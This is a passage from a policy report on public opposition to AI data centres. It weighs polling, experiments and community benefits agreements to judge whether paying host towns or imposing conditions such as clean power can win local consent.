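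One of those objections is to how officials make the decision. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, reported a July 2026 poll of 2,202 registered voters in which 77% were concerned about deals cut without public input, the same share as were concerned about higher bills. Every worry on the list drew at least 73%, so the poll is poor at ranking them. In *Responsible Data Centre Siting*, Peeroo and Wolf (2026) surveyed 204 adults in Potters Bar, a town north of London where a developer has proposed a hyperscale data centre. They found that 62% were opposed and 80% thought residents' views received little or no consideration. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, cites research on data-sharing projects in which backlash was more likely when people learned late that a company was involved. American developers often delay that disclosure on purpose.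 In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centres have signed non-disclosure agreements, according to *Powering Progress*, a guide from the World Resources Institute.

Distrust extends to the companies themselves. Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 1,566 voters in which three in four could not name a company they would trust to run an AI data centre responsibly, or chose none. For *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten (2025) ran a conjoint experiment in Germany, asking people to judge imaginary projects whose features varied at random. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Charging a company such as Microsoft more would not address this preference, because it would still be American.

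Some people object to AI itself. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, reports a randomised experiment comparing responses to data centres, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but treated a data centre proposal as a vote on the AI industry. Some months earlier, however, Ansolabehere had concluded from his survey that Americans judge data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects.

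Dislike of AI cannot easily explain why opposition has grown, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* puts opposition at 61%, up 12 points from February and March 2026, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Perhaps more people came to connect data centres with AI, or perhaps worries about bills, water and neighbours drove the increase, and payment could address some of those.

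| Objection | What could answer it | Would money be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Tariffs, BAAJA's grid charges, a way to limit capacity costs | Mostly, but no rule yet covers capacity prices |
| Water | New pipes, daily caps | Yes, where there is spare water |
| Exhaust and noise | Pollution controls, decibel limits, distance from homes | Only if the company spends it on the fix |
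| Landscape and the character of a place | A smaller building or another site | No |
| Secrecy | Public terms, limits on non-disclosure agreements, a local vote | No |
| Distrust of the company | Deposits, outside monitoring | Partly, since a deposit makes trust less necessary |
| Dislike of AI | Laws on AI | No |

### What the polls and experiments found

Clean power produces the largest swings in the polls. Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,003 registered voters for America Is All In, a climate coalition. Respondents opposed a data centre in their community by 44% to 35%, but supporters outnumbered opponents by 31 points when the question specified clean energy instead of fossil fuels. Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, found a similar gap between fossil-powered and clean-powered data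 centres. Data Centre Review's *Public more likely to back data centres powered by renewables* (2025) reports a YouGov survey with the same pattern in Britain.

Other polls attached different conditions. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* covers a poll that offered AI safety rules but no payment. Becker and Sagatelova (2026), in *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, came closest to testing payment. Their poll for the centre-left group Third Way asked about data centres under clear rules that reimburse communities for water and electricity. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, changed only the information people received.

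| Poll | Sample | Comparison | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Strategy Group, April 2026 | 1,003 US voters | Power source unstated: opposition leads by 9 points | Clean power: support leads by 31 |
| Climate Power, February 2026 | US adults | Fossil power: opposition leads by 16 | Clean power: support leads by 25 |
| YouGov, 2025 | UK public | Fossil power: 20% support | Renewable power: 75% support |
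| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | No AI rules: 21% allow, 57% refuse | AI safety rules: 47% allow, 38% refuse |
| Becker and Sagatelova, March 2026 | 1,000 US voters | None | Reimbursement: 43% support, 41% oppose |
| Clark and Halsey, December 2025 | 2,247 US voters | Water and power use only: over 60% oppose | Use compared with golf courses or homes: little change |

The 40-point swing for clean power is hard to take at face value. The poll's American sponsors campaign for clean energy, and the same people apparently judged data centres with and without it, so they could easily see which answer the sponsors favoured. The question also described an arrangement that no rule yet delivers. Even Ireland's policy lets a data centre open years before its renewables do, and no pollster asked about such a delay. Clean power also seems to have improved people's view of data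 centres' other effects. The share who expected a data centre to lower their utility bills or leave them unchanged rose from 35% to 53%, although using clean power does not determine who pays for the grid.

The effect is probably at least partly real, since three separate polls found it. It also held, though more weakly, where data centres are most contentious. Global Strategy Group interviewed 272 rural voters in counties that had fought over data centres, and a majority supported one that ran on clean power.

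The reimbursement poll gives a much smaller number. Its respondents favoured data centres by 2 points. A month later, Global Strategy Group polled people without mentioning any terms, and they opposed data centres by 9 points. The 11-point difference is the best available guess at how much a promise of payment raises net support, but it is a poor one. The two polls used different wording, and people who rejected data centres in the reimbursement poll had to agree with a statement that gave pollution and higher energy costs as the reasons.

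Giving people more information seems to reduce opposition less than the industry hopes. Clark and Halsey told all their participants how much water and electricity a Microsoft site in Iowa uses. A random third also learned that the water would fill 17 Olympic pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and another third that the electricity would power 100,000 homes. Opposition barely changed. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers: Voters Are Persuadable, But They Want Accountability and Clean Energy* (2026) reports the opposite, a net gain of 31 points among 1,010 voters who heard that modern data centres reuse their cooling water for up to ten years. But Clark and Halsey's random comparison is the sounder design, because the Rainey Center's pollsters asked people whether the statement made them more supportive, and a person can say yes and still vote no. The statement also left out the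 water that many cooling systems evaporate outdoors.

### The price of a yes

In June 2026, University of Virginia researchers surveyed 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a data centre in their area. They asked this group what one-time tax rebate, given to every local resident, would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, which the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) estimated would cost $240 million for a median-sized county. Another 22% would accept only more than $1 million.

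If those answers were sincere, $10,000 each would persuade about half of the non-supporters and lift support from 17% to about 59%. That would be cheap for the company. On Cleanview's estimate, a 1 GW AI data centre brings in $240 million of revenue in roughly eight days. Paying Saline Township's 2,300 residents $10,000 each would cost $23 million, compared with the $14 million the township negotiated.

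Judging by the same figure, fair electricity prices are unlikely to settle the matter. Data centres' effect on capacity prices could add $118 a year to an average home's bill in PJM. If that increase lasted for ever, it would be worth about $2,400 today at 5% interest. A household of two and a half people would want $25,000, at $10,000 each. So, on these answers, refunding the increase would cover less than a tenth of what the median non-supporter is asking for.

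People may ask for far more than they would accept. In *Beyond the single binary choice format for eliciting willingness to accept*, Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues (2025) worked with a large energy company to estimate the compensation people would want for wind turbines in their own municipality. Answers to open-ended questions, which let people name a sum, did not agree with responses to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The $10,000 figure looks like an open-ended answer, so it could be well off.

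The price also rises with income. The median was $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 a year, $25,000 in the middle group and $50,000 above $150,000. A developer seeking the cheapest consent would therefore go to poorer places, which already have more than their share of polluting plants. Compensation could satisfy each host town and still lead to a distribution of data centres that many people would call unjust.

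### When an offer of money lowers support

An offer of money can make people less willing to accept a project, although economists usually assume it can only make them more willing. The best-known evidence comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste store. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents there in 1993 and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). When asked whether they would accept the store, 50.8% said yes. When the same question included yearly compensation of about $2,200 to $6,500 per person, acceptance fell to 24.6%. The researchers then raised the offer to those who had refused, and only one person changed their answer.

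Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the fall as crowding out. Without money, villagers saw a national problem that somebody had to solve, and about half thought it their duty to help. Once money was offered, they asked whether the deal was worth it to them, and for many it was not. A related explanation is that people saw the money as a bribe, so that accepting it would mean selling their neighbours' safety. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also asked whether people took a large payment as a sign of hidden danger, and almost nobody did.

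The result may not carry over to data centres, because payment can only crowd out a sense of duty that people already have. Half of Wolfenschiessen's residents would have accepted the waste without payment, whereas only about one American in six supports a local data centre before any money is offered. Politicians have tried to create a sense of duty by citing competition with China, but the argument has not caught on. In the Rainey Center's poll, voters ranked beating China last of seven priorities for data centres, and by 48% to 28% they would put local concerns first even if more data centres went overseas. Because there is so little support to lose, an offer of cash is less likely to backfire than it was in Switzerland.

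The bribe problem is more likely to apply to data centres, because their owners are rich private companies that often settle the sum with officials in private. Europeans also seem to dislike letting money decide who gets energy. In AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe* (2025), respondents ranked willingness to pay more as the least relevant reason for priority access to energy in a shortage, and public health as the most relevant.

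*The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities* (1996), Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling's review of surveys and siting disputes, found that compensation helped win acceptance for landfills and prisons but had serious limits for nuclear waste. Its success seems to depend on whether people already regard the facility as legitimate and reasonably safe, so that the money makes up for a nuisance they understand. A data centre with quiet fans and clean exhaust is much closer to a landfill than to a nuclear waste store in this respect, but one with dozens of turbines and no stack monitors is not. If its developer offered cash before installing pollution controls, residents would probably see the money as a substitute for them.

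### Towns that set terms

Such a bargain usually takes the form of a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises particular benefits or limits in return for support or approval. These agreements are rare for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes a 2026 search through news stories and public-records requests. The search found eight agreements, but only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was a fully signed community benefits agreement that anyone could read online.

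Lancaster's terms are strict on paper. The developers must provide $20 million for sustainability and the local economy and use 100% clean energy. Each campus may take no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day, about as much as 150 homes use indoors. Noise may not exceed the level before construction, which is stricter than Saline Township's 55 decibels if the area is quiet. The city enforces financial penalties for violations. But FAS points out that the agreement leaves much of its substance to plans the developers will submit later. The $20 million also comes to about $350 per city resident, far less than $10,000.

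St. Louis concentrated on tax revenue. It expects $432.3 million in local taxes over ten years from a data centre in its Armory district, and from 2029 it will compare each year's receipts with the projection. The developer owes $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall. If receipts came in 40% low, the city would be short $173 million and recover $26 million. WRI describes this as guaranteeing 15% of the projection. That gives the city some protection, but a council that approved the project on the strength of $432 million might have expected more.

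Residents of Perry, Ohio, wrote their own terms in Issue 16, which voters approved on 3 November. It requires a financial guarantee from a hyperscale data centre in return for tax incentives, as Hunter reports. The idea is the same as in St. Louis, but Issue 16 is a standing rule that binds future officials in their negotiations. A developer that asks for no tax break would seem to owe no guarantee, and the measure does nothing about noise or water. El Dorado and Americus, in Kansas, voted for bans instead.

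| Place | Terms | Who set them | What residents thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million, clean power, caps on water and noise | City and developers | A local group said the city shut the public out |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Payment of 15% of any tax shortfall | City and developer | No vote |
| Saline Township, Michigan | $14 million, noise limit, no water cooling | Township, under a lawsuit | Some thought it far too little |
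| Perry, Ohio | Financial guarantee in return for tax incentives | Voters | Approved |
| El Dorado and Americus, Kansas | None, because large data centres are banned | Voters | Approved the bans |
| Matthews, North Carolina | Taxes worth half the town's budget, on offer | Developer | Messages to the mayor were overwhelmingly against |

The table cannot show that these terms win residents over, because in most of these places officials accepted the terms and nobody asked the residents. Officials and the public differ widely in how they talk about data centres. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, used a language model to classify remarks about data centres at 1,707 local government meetings. Positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials spoke, while negative remarks led by about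 60 points where members of the public did most of the talking. People who come to meetings are angrier than people who stay at home, but the officials who sign agreements are not typical of the community either.

Perry's vote shows only that its voters wanted guarantees. They might have preferred a ban if the ballot had offered one. None of the measures Hunter describes made voters choose between a ban and payments. Matthews is the clearest case of a town refusing money, since the tax revenue was very large for a town that size. But it was ordinary revenue, and nobody had promised to cover the particular harms.

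Better design could make agreements more persuasive. WRI recommends that the parent company sign alongside the project's own company, and that developers fund independent engineers and lawyers for residents. It also wants agreements to allow for revision, like the Stillwater Good Neighbor Agreement between a Montana mine and its neighbours, which the parties have amended several times. Governments can also direct more of the money to the places that bear the harm. Memphis decided in 2025 to spend a quarter of its property tax from AI data centres within five miles of them. This benefits the people who live near the turbines, but the rest of the city pays for it, because the company owes no more tax than before. Germany's government plans to give host municipalities a larger share of the trade tax on data centres, Silicon Saxony reports.

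Some states limit what local governments can demand. Texas bars them from requiring these agreements, and Tennessee bars them from making one a condition of state incentives or tax breaks. Residents there have to bargain privately, without the power to refuse a permit.

### What happened after companies promised to pay

Opposition rose by 12 points in the months around and after the White House pledge. This is weak evidence that payment wouldn't win communities over, because in May only 9% of voters had heard that companies had signed the pledge, according to the Rainey Center. Once told about it, 56% supported it, but the question described it as "requiring" companies to build their own power plants, which it does not. Asked whether a voluntary pledge was enough, 15% said yes and 61% wanted Congress to make it law.

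Ohio offers a better test because AEP Ohio's tariff has applied to new data centres since July 2025. Sixteen months later, the state was one of the centres of the opposition. Sivaram (2026), in *Data Centers Are on the November Ballot in These 18 Ohio Communities*, listed places where voters would decide on restrictions. Costello and Nissley (2026), in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, reported that voters overwhelmingly chose them. One of the disputes was in Grove City, a Columbus suburb in AEP Ohio's service area. Geniusz (2026), in *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots*, reported that residents and city leaders there were at odds over a campus of at least six server buildings.

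A binding tariff therefore did not calm opposition in Ohio, but it had little chance to, because it did not change the capacity price and households could not see any increase it prevented.

Supporters of charges conclude that nobody has really tried them, since Virginia's new terms and BAAJA's grid charges have yet to take effect. They can also point to polls in which the public prefers payment to a ban. In Global Strategy Group's survey, 76% wanted data centres to pay the full cost of the energy and grid equipment they need. Becker and Sagatelova found that 61% thought making technology companies cover their electricity costs would reduce prices for working people, while 48% thought a pause in construction would. Third Way's *No Free Ride* cites Jay, the Maine mill town that Governor Mills wanted to exempt from her state's moratorium, as a community that made a deal.

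These arguments are right about the timing, but the polls are weaker evidence than they suggest. The 76% must include many people who oppose data centres and want any that arrive to pay. These views are compatible, and *Reining in Big Tech*, a guide by Noel and Pazik from the consumer group Public Citizen, combines them. It recommends that data centres pay the full cost of their power and post bonds for clearing the site, and that states and towns consider a pause until such protections exist. Jay had just lost a fifth of its tax base, so its willingness is weak evidence of how a comfortable suburb would respond.

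Opponents worry that once a town starts bargaining over payment, refusing a project looks like holding out for more, and a board that wants to approve it can present a park or a training fund as proof that it listened. They have seen promises used this way before. Food & Water Watch (2026) argues that technology companies point to renewable projects supposedly in development while gas supplies over 40% of data centres' electricity. Polling in Virginia, which has received data centre revenue for years, gives opponents some support. In 2023, 69% of the state's voters said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, but that share has since fallen sharply, according to a poll reported in The Spokesman-Review. Support for tax breaks for data centres fell from 61% to 37%.

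The objection is strongest where residents have already said no and officials reopen the question by offering money. It is much weaker where residents vote after seeing the terms, because they can still reject the project, so the payment is an offer rather than compensation for a decision already made. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48% said the community should have the main say through a public vote, and only 9% chose the federal government.

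Janesville, Wisconsin, may be the first proper test. The developer of any large project at its former car plant must now win a vote of the town's residents. A vote in favour would show that a good enough offer can work in at least one town, on land that was already industrial, though farmland beside people's homes would be a harder case.
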